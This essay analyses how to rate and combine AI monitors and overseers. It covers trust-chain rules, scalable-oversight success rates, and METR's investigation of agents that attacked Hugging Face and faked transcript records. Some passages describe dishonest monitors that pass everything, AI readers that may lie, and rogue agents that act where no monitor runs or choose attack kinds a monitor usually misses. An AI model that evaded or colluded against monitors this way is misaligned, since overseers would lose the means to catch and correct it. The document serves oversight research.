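Suppose a reviewer strongly distrusts a monitor, with an opinion of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the monitor reports that a transcript is clean, with an opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the reviewer thinks the monitor is ignorant, the ordinary rule applies and the reviewer learns almost nothing from the report. If the reviewer thinks the monitor always reports the opposite of what it believes, a different rule applies, in which the reviewer's disbelief in the monitor turns the monitor's belief into disbelief and vice versa.

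| The reviewer thinks the monitor is | Belief that the transcript is clean | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Always saying the opposite | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

A reviewer learns nothing from an ignorant monitor's report, but has good reason to open the transcript after a report from a monitor that consistently lies. Few liars are that consistent, and Jøsang and colleagues advise using the second rule only where the situation makes it plausible. They also doubt that this rule makes sense over more than two links.

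A third rule uses the recommender's general reputation in place of evidence. In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, a stranger arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person they meet to recommend a mechanic. If 99% of the citizens give good advice, ignoring the answer would be silly. But the rule can give the stranger a belief of 0.99 in the mechanic even though they have no evidence about the citizen they asked, and the problem could get worse in longer chains. Jøsang and colleagues suggest using the rule only for the last link, and think there may be no single rule that suits every situation.

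### Counting the same evidence twice

The discounting rule also requires the opinions in a chain to be independent, so the same source must not appear twice. This is hard to ensure when several people or models pass on advice. Jøsang and colleagues imagine an agent that gives its opinion to six others, who then advise one another. Every opinion in the group, including the agents' opinions of each other, is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The last agent hears from all six others and does not realise that everything they say originally came from the first.

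If it combines every possible path as though the paths were independent, it gets (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), which makes it more certain than the only agent that had any evidence. Using only the first agent's advice would have given it (0.49, 0.07, 0.44).

Jøsang and colleagues offer another way to combine opinions that rest on the same observations, which is to average the counts instead of adding them. Suppose two evaluators watched a monitor handle the same 18 cases, and both counted 16 good results and 2 bad ones. Adding their counts gives 32 and 4, which cuts the uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.05, although nobody has seen a new case. Averaging leaves it at 0.10. When the observations overlap only in part, the person combining the opinions has to know how much they overlap. AI overseers can also make the same errors without sharing any observations, so tracing where each report came from is not enough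 to show that the reports are independent.

### Models that check stronger models

Some plans for overseeing very capable AI depend on long chains. People check a model somewhat more capable than the AI they already trust, then use it to check a more capable one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

They treated each check as a game between a checker and a model that tries to get past it, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the checker has a rating of G and its opponent has H, the checker's chance of winning is

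1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A checker rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one as a checker and one as an opponent. They compared these with a rating of its general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that a model's skill in a game stays flat until it is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and eventually levels off. The slope of that line can differ between checkers and their opponents. In debate, more able models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In a game where one model hides a flaw in computer code and another looks for it, general ability helped the model hiding the flaw more.

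To model a chain, Engels and colleagues divide the gap in general ability between the first checker and the final model into equal steps. Each model, once checked, checks the next one. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply each step's chance of success.

Adding steps makes each check easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the final model is 400 points more able than the first checker, every point of general ability adds one point to both skills, and the game gives checkers a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents. A single check then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each check succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%. If the game gave checkers no advantage, one step would be best, but it would succeed only 9% of the time.

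The table gives their estimates for four real games at a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | The checker's job | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

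Debate looks much safer than it is, because a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap widens. A developer might also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If any failure were permanent, a 51.7% chance of success would fall to 27% over two generations.

These are calculations from fitted curves. The experiments tested only single checks, and Engels and colleagues warn that the steps in a real chain may depend on each other in ways that make errors add up or cancel out. The opposing models were also instructed to play a role, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently.

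The calculation assumes that every checker is honest. Once a model has been successfully checked, it counts as trusted and does its best to catch the next model. The study does not cover the possibility that debaters might work together to fool the judge. Like EigenTrust, the calculation treats a participant that succeeds on one test as trustworthy to judge others.

This assumption affects how long the chain should be. In the invented example, a two-step chain succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single check. But if more than about 13% of the models that pass the first check would approve the next model whatever it did, the two-step chain succeeds less than half the time, and the developer should use a single check. A rating of the middle model's skill at finding flaws would not help the developer decide, because the decision depends on whether that model would report them.

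### METR's chain of AI readers

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how these problems arise in practice. About 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed sub-agents, so a finding could pass from a transcript to a sub-agent, then to the agent that summarised its work, then to an investigator and finally to the public.

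Even the transcripts were not fully reliable, because the attacking agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of them. However, the fakes METR found were only small, obvious tests.

METR gave three warnings about its AI readers, and they correspond roughly to competence, independence and honesty.

It warned that the readers had probably made errors nobody had caught. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR did the most to check for such errors. Its staff checked findings by hand where they could, although the readers had produced well over a thousand pages. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and found that their estimates were right to within a few seconds or minutes.

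To check whether any transcripts were missing, METR had an AI reader trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. It found a likely author for 99. But such searches can miss things. In an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, METR had traced 3 of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and a more detailed search by OpenAI traced 6. METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. An early search for deception missed the faked records. METR noticed them in follow-up work and ran a search specifically for them, which still missed several cases.

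The second warning was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This is partly a failure of competence, but it also means the reader was not an independent check on that agent. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, an agent used stolen access to submit a malicious change with a harmless description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second reader to review the case, and that reader suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. METR changed its instructions to the readers, which helped somewhat, and its staff read selected passages themselves. METR still warned that its account might be too charitable to the agents or overstate how impressive they were.

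METR's third warning was that its readers might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly joined in forbidden activity during the incident, and METR worried that reading about agents working together might make it more inclined to do the same. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have noticed any. Hand checks could expose a false statement, but neither they nor catch rates like those in Hall and Thompson's pilot could show whether the reader had lied or made a mistake. METR's main response was to tell its readers about the risk.

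METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but that people could not have done the work in six days. It is less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones.

How much less confident it should be depends on the finding. In Jøsang's terms, 20 correct estimates out of 20 give an opinion of (0.91, 0, 0.09) about the timestamps. Without a test that can separate lies from mistakes, an opinion about the AI readers' honesty has to stay close to (0, 0, 1), which is complete uncertainty, perhaps with some disbelief because of what the same model did in the attack. A single score for the readers would make either the timestamps look too doubtful or their summaries of other agents' motives look too trustworthy.

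## How should the dimensions be combined, and when is one number enough?

A company that rates its AI overseers on several dimensions still has to decide whether to rely on a particular overseer. It can take a weighted average of the ratings, set a minimum for each dimension, or use the ratings to calculate how likely the overseer's verdict is to be right.

### Two overseers under three rules

In an invented example, Overseer S has a 94% chance of being honest and, if honest, catches 99% of bad work. Overseer T has a 99% chance of being honest and, if honest, catches 85% of bad work. Either overseer passes 95% of good work if honest and passes everything if dishonest. The company requires at least 95% for honesty and 80% for competence.

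| | Overseer S | Overseer T |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 94% | 99% |
| Competence | 99% | 85% |
| Average with equal weights | 96.5% | 92% |
| Meets both minimums | No | Yes |
| How many times likelier good work is than bad to get one pass | 13.7 | 6.0 |
| How many times likelier good work is than bad to get two passes | 15.1 | 28.0 |

Overseer S has the higher average but doesn't meet the minimums. By the probability calculation, S is the better choice if the company has each piece of work read once, and T is better if the work must pass two separate readings. If T is honest, it passes the same bad work twice only 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, so the second reading catches most of the bad work that the first one missed. A second reading doesn't help if S is dishonest, because S passes the bad work both times.

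This assumes that an honest overseer's mistakes in the two readings are unrelated. If the overseer repeated its first verdict, the second reading would add no information, and S would still be the better choice.

The average depends heavily on its weights. Overseer T scores higher than S once honesty gets more than about 74% of the weight, and the ratings are no basis for choosing 50% over 80%. Griffiths's formula multiplies the factors instead of adding them, so a low rating reduces the score more, but somebody still has to set the weights.

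Minimums suit requirements that nothing else can make up for, such as an auditor's licence. But if the minimum is a 95% chance of being honest, an overseer with a 94% chance fails just as one with a 10% chance does, and a company can rarely measure honesty well enough to tell 94% from 95%.

### How much a pass should count

The probability calculation needs two figures for competence. Suppose a monitor passes 95% of good work and 10% of bad work. Good work is 9.5 times as likely to pass as bad work, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. To find the odds that a passed piece of work is good, the company multiplies the odds before the check by this ratio. If nine pieces in ten are good, the odds go from 9 to 1 up to 85.5 to 1, so about 1.2% of passed work is bad.

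Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the monitor is dishonest and passes everything. Overall, it passes good work with probability 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.951, and bad work with probability 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.118. The ratio falls to about 8. The table shows how the same 2% chance affects better monitors.

| Bad work that an honest monitor passes | Ratio if it is certainly honest | Ratio with a 2% chance of dishonesty |
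|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 95 | 31.9 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 45.3 |
| 0% | No limit | 47.6 |

Doubt about a monitor's honesty therefore limits how much its competence can add. With a 2% chance of dishonesty, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.02 = 50, even if the monitor makes no mistakes.

The cap affects what a company should improve first. If its monitor misses 10% of bad work, cutting that to 1% raises the ratio from 8.1 to 31.9, while removing all doubt about honesty raises it only to 9.5. Once the monitor misses 1%, removing the doubt triples the ratio to 95, while catching all bad work would raise it only to 47.6. An equally weighted average of competence and honesty doesn't reflect this difference, because two more percentage points of honesty raise it by one point at any miss rate.

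The possibility that a monitor is dishonestly passing everything also makes its passes weaker evidence, but not its flags. When honest, the monitor in the first row flags 90% of bad work and 5% of good work, so a flag is 18 times as likely on bad work as on good. When dishonest, it never flags anything, so any flag must have come from the monitor acting honestly, and the ratio remains 18 to 1. A reviewer who suspects a monitor of covering for bad work should therefore doubt its passes but still act on its flags.

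Independence affects the calculation through the miss rate, so the company should measure that rate on bad work by the worker it wants to check. Suppose the worker and the monitor each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. By the false agreement formula, the monitor accepts 37% of the false claims that the worker accepted. If the monitor still passes 95% of true claims, the ratio for a pass falls from 9.5 to 2.6, a much larger drop than the 2% chance of dishonesty caused.

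### When more agreement means less

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) studied the same kind of cap in police line-ups. In the experiments they drew on, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They added a 1% chance that the police had run the line-up so badly that every witness had a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. They assumed that the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent before any witness spoke.

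Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees makes guilt less likely, because unanimity among so many is more typical of a biased line-up. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues cite an ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges voted unanimously for death.

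The same thing happens with the monitor that misses 10% of bad work and has a 2% chance of being dishonest. If its honest mistakes are independent across readings, the ratio is 8.1 after one pass, 30 after two and 41 after three, but it falls back to 30 after ten passes in a row. An honest monitor that read good work ten times would wrongly reject it at least once about 40% of the time, so an unbroken run of passes suggests a monitor that passes everything.

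### The case for one number

To decide whether to release work that has passed the check, a company needs only the monitor's likelihood ratio, the odds before the check that the work is good, and how bad releasing bad work is compared with holding back good work. If it is 200 times as bad, the company should release passed work only when the odds that it is good are better than 200 to 1. If nine pieces in ten are good before the check, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the monitor's likelihood ratio has to be above 200/9, or about 22.

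A ratio of 31.9 is high enough, so the doubt about honesty, which lowered it from 95, doesn't change the decision. If releasing bad work costs 500 times as much, the company needs a ratio of about 56, and the doubt does change the decision. The company can still decide using 31.9 alone, because that figure already includes the doubt. But it needs the separate ratings to calculate the figure and to see that more competence alone would never raise it to 56.

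A likelihood ratio is also easy to compare and audit. An outside evaluator with labelled cases can recalculate its competence part by counting how many good and bad pieces a monitor passed, but can't check in the same way whether honesty deserved 40% of the weight in an average.

But the ratio holds only for one kind of verdict on one kind of work. It changes if the mix of bad work changes, if another model does the work, or if the company changes the monitor's flagging threshold. A monitor that gives scores from 1 to 10 needs a separate ratio for each score.

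The overseer's rating has to exclude the prior odds that the work being checked contains a problem, because those odds describe the work. They can matter more than the rating. If one transcript in a thousand contains an attack, and the overseer is 18 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless transcript (a likelihood ratio of 18), a flag is right only about 1.8% of the time. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) contrasts this kind of case with DNA evidence, where a likelihood ratio of around a trillion can leave little doubt even if the suspect was one of a million possible people.

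Accuracy mixes up the overseer and the work. If 1% of transcripts contain attacks, a monitor that passes everything is 99% accurate. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, proposed a single score without this flaw. They wanted to rank people who label data online for small payments, some of whom answer at random. In terms of a monitor, their score is

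(share of bad work flagged + share of good work passed − 1)².

The score is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth, including one who passes everything. Raykar and Yu used it in an algorithm that removes random annotators. The algorithm's final labels were at least as accurate as those from earlier methods, and it needed far fewer annotators.

This score is not enough to decide how far to rely on a pass. A monitor that flags 90% of bad work and passes 95% of good work scores 0.72, as does one that flags 99% and passes 86%. But good work is 9.5 times as likely as bad work to pass the first monitor, and 86 times as likely to pass the second. The score is also squared, so an annotator who is always wrong scores as well as one who is always right. Raykar and Yu intended this, since anyone who detects such an annotator can reverse the labels. A monitor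 that lies only about certain attacks would be harder to correct.

Without the square, the score is a standard summary of test quality called Youden's J, which matters when a company wants to estimate how common bad work is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the correction:

share of bad work = (share flagged + share of good work passed − 1) / J.

If the monitor flags 90% of bad work, passes 95% of good work and flags 6.7% of all transcripts, the estimated share of bad work is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 2%, where 0.85 is the monitor's J. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would change the estimate by ten points, so a low J is a good reason not to use a monitor to estimate how common bad work is.

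### What annotator models found

Statisticians who model how people label data have compared single ratings with fuller profiles for decades. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating how often each observer makes each kind of error in patient records, even when nobody knows the patient's true condition.

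Each observer has a table showing how often they give each answer for each possible true answer. The algorithm can start by treating the majority's answer as the truth. It estimates every observer's table from those majority answers, uses the tables to recalculate the probability that each possible answer is true, and repeats both steps with the updated probabilities until the results stop changing much.

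A reliable observer can then outvote several poor ones. Suppose two monitors that are each wrong 30% of the time call a transcript clean, and a third that is wrong 5% of the time says it contains an attack. If attacks and clean transcripts are equally common, the odds of an attack are

(0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² = 3.5 to 1.

The transcript therefore has a 78% chance of containing an attack, although most of the monitors called it clean.

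These tables can grow large. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival way of combining AI judges' ratings, notes that a judge with K possible ratings has K(K − 1) separate probabilities. That is 2 for a monitor that only passes or flags, and 90 for one that rates severity from 1 to 10. *AGORA* also proves that if quality is continuous rather than divided into classes, more data cannot fully correct the error in Dawid and Skene's model. A simple average of the judges' ratings can then be more accurate.

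GLAD, a 2009 model by Whitehill and colleagues, gives each annotator one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD assumes annotators make false positives and false negatives equally often. GLAD therefore cannot describe a monitor that rarely misses an attack but often raises a false alarm.

A year later, Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, went the other way and gave each annotator three kinds of rating:

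- **Competence** is how clearly the annotator perceives an image.
- **Expertise** is how much weight they give to each of its features, such as the shape of a bird's beak.
- **Bias** is how much evidence they need before they answer yes.

Online workers looked at photographs and said whether each contained a duck. There were 240 photographs, and 40 workers judged each one. Ducks appeared in 100 photographs, Canada geese in 50, and red-necked grebes in 50, while the other 40 showed no birds or only tiny ones. Using only these answers, the model found about three groups of workers. One group picked out only ducks, another also counted grebes as ducks, and a third counted both grebes and geese.

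| Way of combining the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| GLAD, with one number per worker | 60.4% |
| Majority vote, with no ratings | 68.3% |
| Welinder and colleagues' model | 75.4% |

GLAD, which gives each worker one number, did worse than using no numbers at all, probably because it has no term for bias. In simulations, Welinder and colleagues found that GLAD fell behind a majority vote when annotators differed greatly in how readily they said yes. The result therefore supports recording misses and false alarms separately, but it is weaker evidence for rating overseers on every kind of task. The researchers also chose the birds because they expected people to confuse them. On simulated data, their model was only slightly better than the others, and it needed more data when it had more dimensions to estimate.

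In another of their tests, some workers misread an ambiguous instruction and gave reversed answers. The model corrected for this by reversing the answers back. It would have made the same correction for workers who were lying, so a rating from such a model cannot replace a separate test of honesty.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that annotators' errors are unrelated once the true answer is known, and AI judges break this assumption. When Kohli applied it to nine AI judges, it got 70.7% of the main dataset right, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On three other datasets, it scored between 0.1 points below and 0.8 points above the majority vote. If most of a panel shares a mistake, the method treats the mistake as the correct answer and lowers its rating of any judge that disagrees.

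### How many labelled cases a profile needs

A company can avoid this problem by testing overseers on cases with known answers, but it needs many of them. To estimate a miss rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

bad cases. For a miss rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or 457 cases. Ten domains need 4,570.

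Only bad cases count towards this total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses only cases known to be bad to estimate the share of bad work that a judge catches, and only cases known to be good to estimate the share of good work that it passes. If one transcript in a hundred is bad, a company that labels ordinary transcripts would have to read about 45,700 to find 457 bad ones. To estimate how common bad work is, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the labels between good and bad cases adaptively, which makes the estimate more precise.

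Showing that a monitor is very good takes even more testing. To show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of bad work, a company has to test it on about 300 bad cases without a single miss. If the monitor misses even one, the company needs more cases.

A large sample does not help if the synthetic attacks in it are unlike real ones. If the monitor that AISI tested passed 95% of good work, it would be 475 times as likely to pass good work as an attack at its lowest measured miss rate (0.2%), and about 4 times as likely at its highest (23%). AISI says that showing synthetic attacks represent what agents do in real use is an unsolved problem.

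The company cannot estimate the 2% chance of dishonesty from test attacks, so it needs other evidence, such as results from a test like MASK. It can then check whether a different estimate would change the decision. Raising the chance of dishonesty from 0.5% to 5% lowers the ratio only from 9.1 to 6.6 for the monitor that misses 10% of bad work, but from 64 to 16 for the monitor that misses 1%.

### Sharing evidence between domains

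A company needs fewer cases if it estimates each domain's miss rate partly from results in the other domains, which statisticians call partial pooling. For example, if a monitor's miss rate is 5% across all domains, the company could count that as 100 earlier cases with 5 misses and add them to each domain's results.

| Domain | Bad cases tested | Missed | Miss rate without pooling | Miss rate with pooling |
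|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked passwords | 20 | 3 | 15% | 6.7% |
| Deleted files | 200 | 30 | 15% | 11.7% |
| Tampering with training data | 10 | 10 | 100% | 13.6% |

Three misses in twenty on leaked passwords could easily be bad luck, so it makes sense to move that estimate towards the overall rate. There is more evidence for deleted files, so that estimate moves less. Pooling gives a badly wrong answer for tampering, where the monitor missed all ten attacks. A monitor with a 5% miss rate would almost never do that, so the company should treat this result as a blind spot and leave it out of the pool.

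The right amount of pooling depends on how similar the domains are. If the company has evidence that monitors perform about equally well in all of them, it can give the overall rate as much weight as several hundred cases. If performance varies widely, it should give the overall rate less weight. Using one number for everything is the extreme version of pooling, in which the company assumes the domains don't differ at all.

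Companies also pool evidence when they test a judge on one model's work and then use that judge to check another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing the test results assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' work. Judges tend to share mistakes with some models more than others, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

### Ratings that people and models can game

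Once a rating affects who gets hired or which model a company installs, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. With an average, they can improve whatever is easiest, such as the clarity of explanations, and the halo effect may then raise their other ratings too. With minimums, they have little reason to keep improving once they meet each one. With likelihood ratios, they have a reason to test on easy attacks.

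An independent evaluator can decide in advance which ratings to publish, so that developers can't quote only the most flattering ones. It can also draw hidden test cases from a pool that changes over time, which makes the tests harder to prepare for.

Detailed ratings carry a risk that single scores don't. If a company publishes its monitor's catch rates for each kind of attack, a worker model that reads them can choose a kind that the monitor usually misses. The company could give the full profile to its outside evaluator and publish only the overall result, but the public would then have to rely on the evaluator.

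### Apollo Research's claims about monitors

In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, proposed something close to a trust profile for practical use. They write for Apollo Research, and their starting point is that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, have become the main check on the agents it uses in-house. They list six claims about monitoring, which begin with these three:

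- **Coverage.** Monitors run everywhere the company uses AI agents internally.
- **Capability.** If a "rogue internal deployment" occurred, broadly meaning that an AI system was operating inside the company outside its control, the monitors would detect it.
- **Trust.** The monitors are trusted.

The claims follow an approach from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a company's safety claims. Apollo is examining four other areas in its pilot at OpenAI, although one of them also concerns detection.

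Capability corresponds to competence by domain. Trust is closest to honesty, since researchers usually call a monitor trusted if they are confident it is not working against its developer. Coverage does not belong in a trust profile because it describes where the company has installed the monitor, and even the best monitor catches nothing in a system it is not connected to.

Testing each claim separately works like setting a minimum for each, since strong evidence for one does not make up for the failure of another. A probability model would instead multiply their probabilities. If monitors cover 95% of internal use, catch 90% of what they see and have a 98% chance of being honest, the chance of detecting a rogue agent in a randomly chosen place is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%.

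An agent trying to avoid detection will look for unmonitored places to act. If 5% of internal use has no monitor and the agent can find it and act only there, its chance of detection falls to zero. A strict minimum for coverage is therefore safer than a high average, and monika_j and Hobbhahn set that minimum at 100% of internal use.
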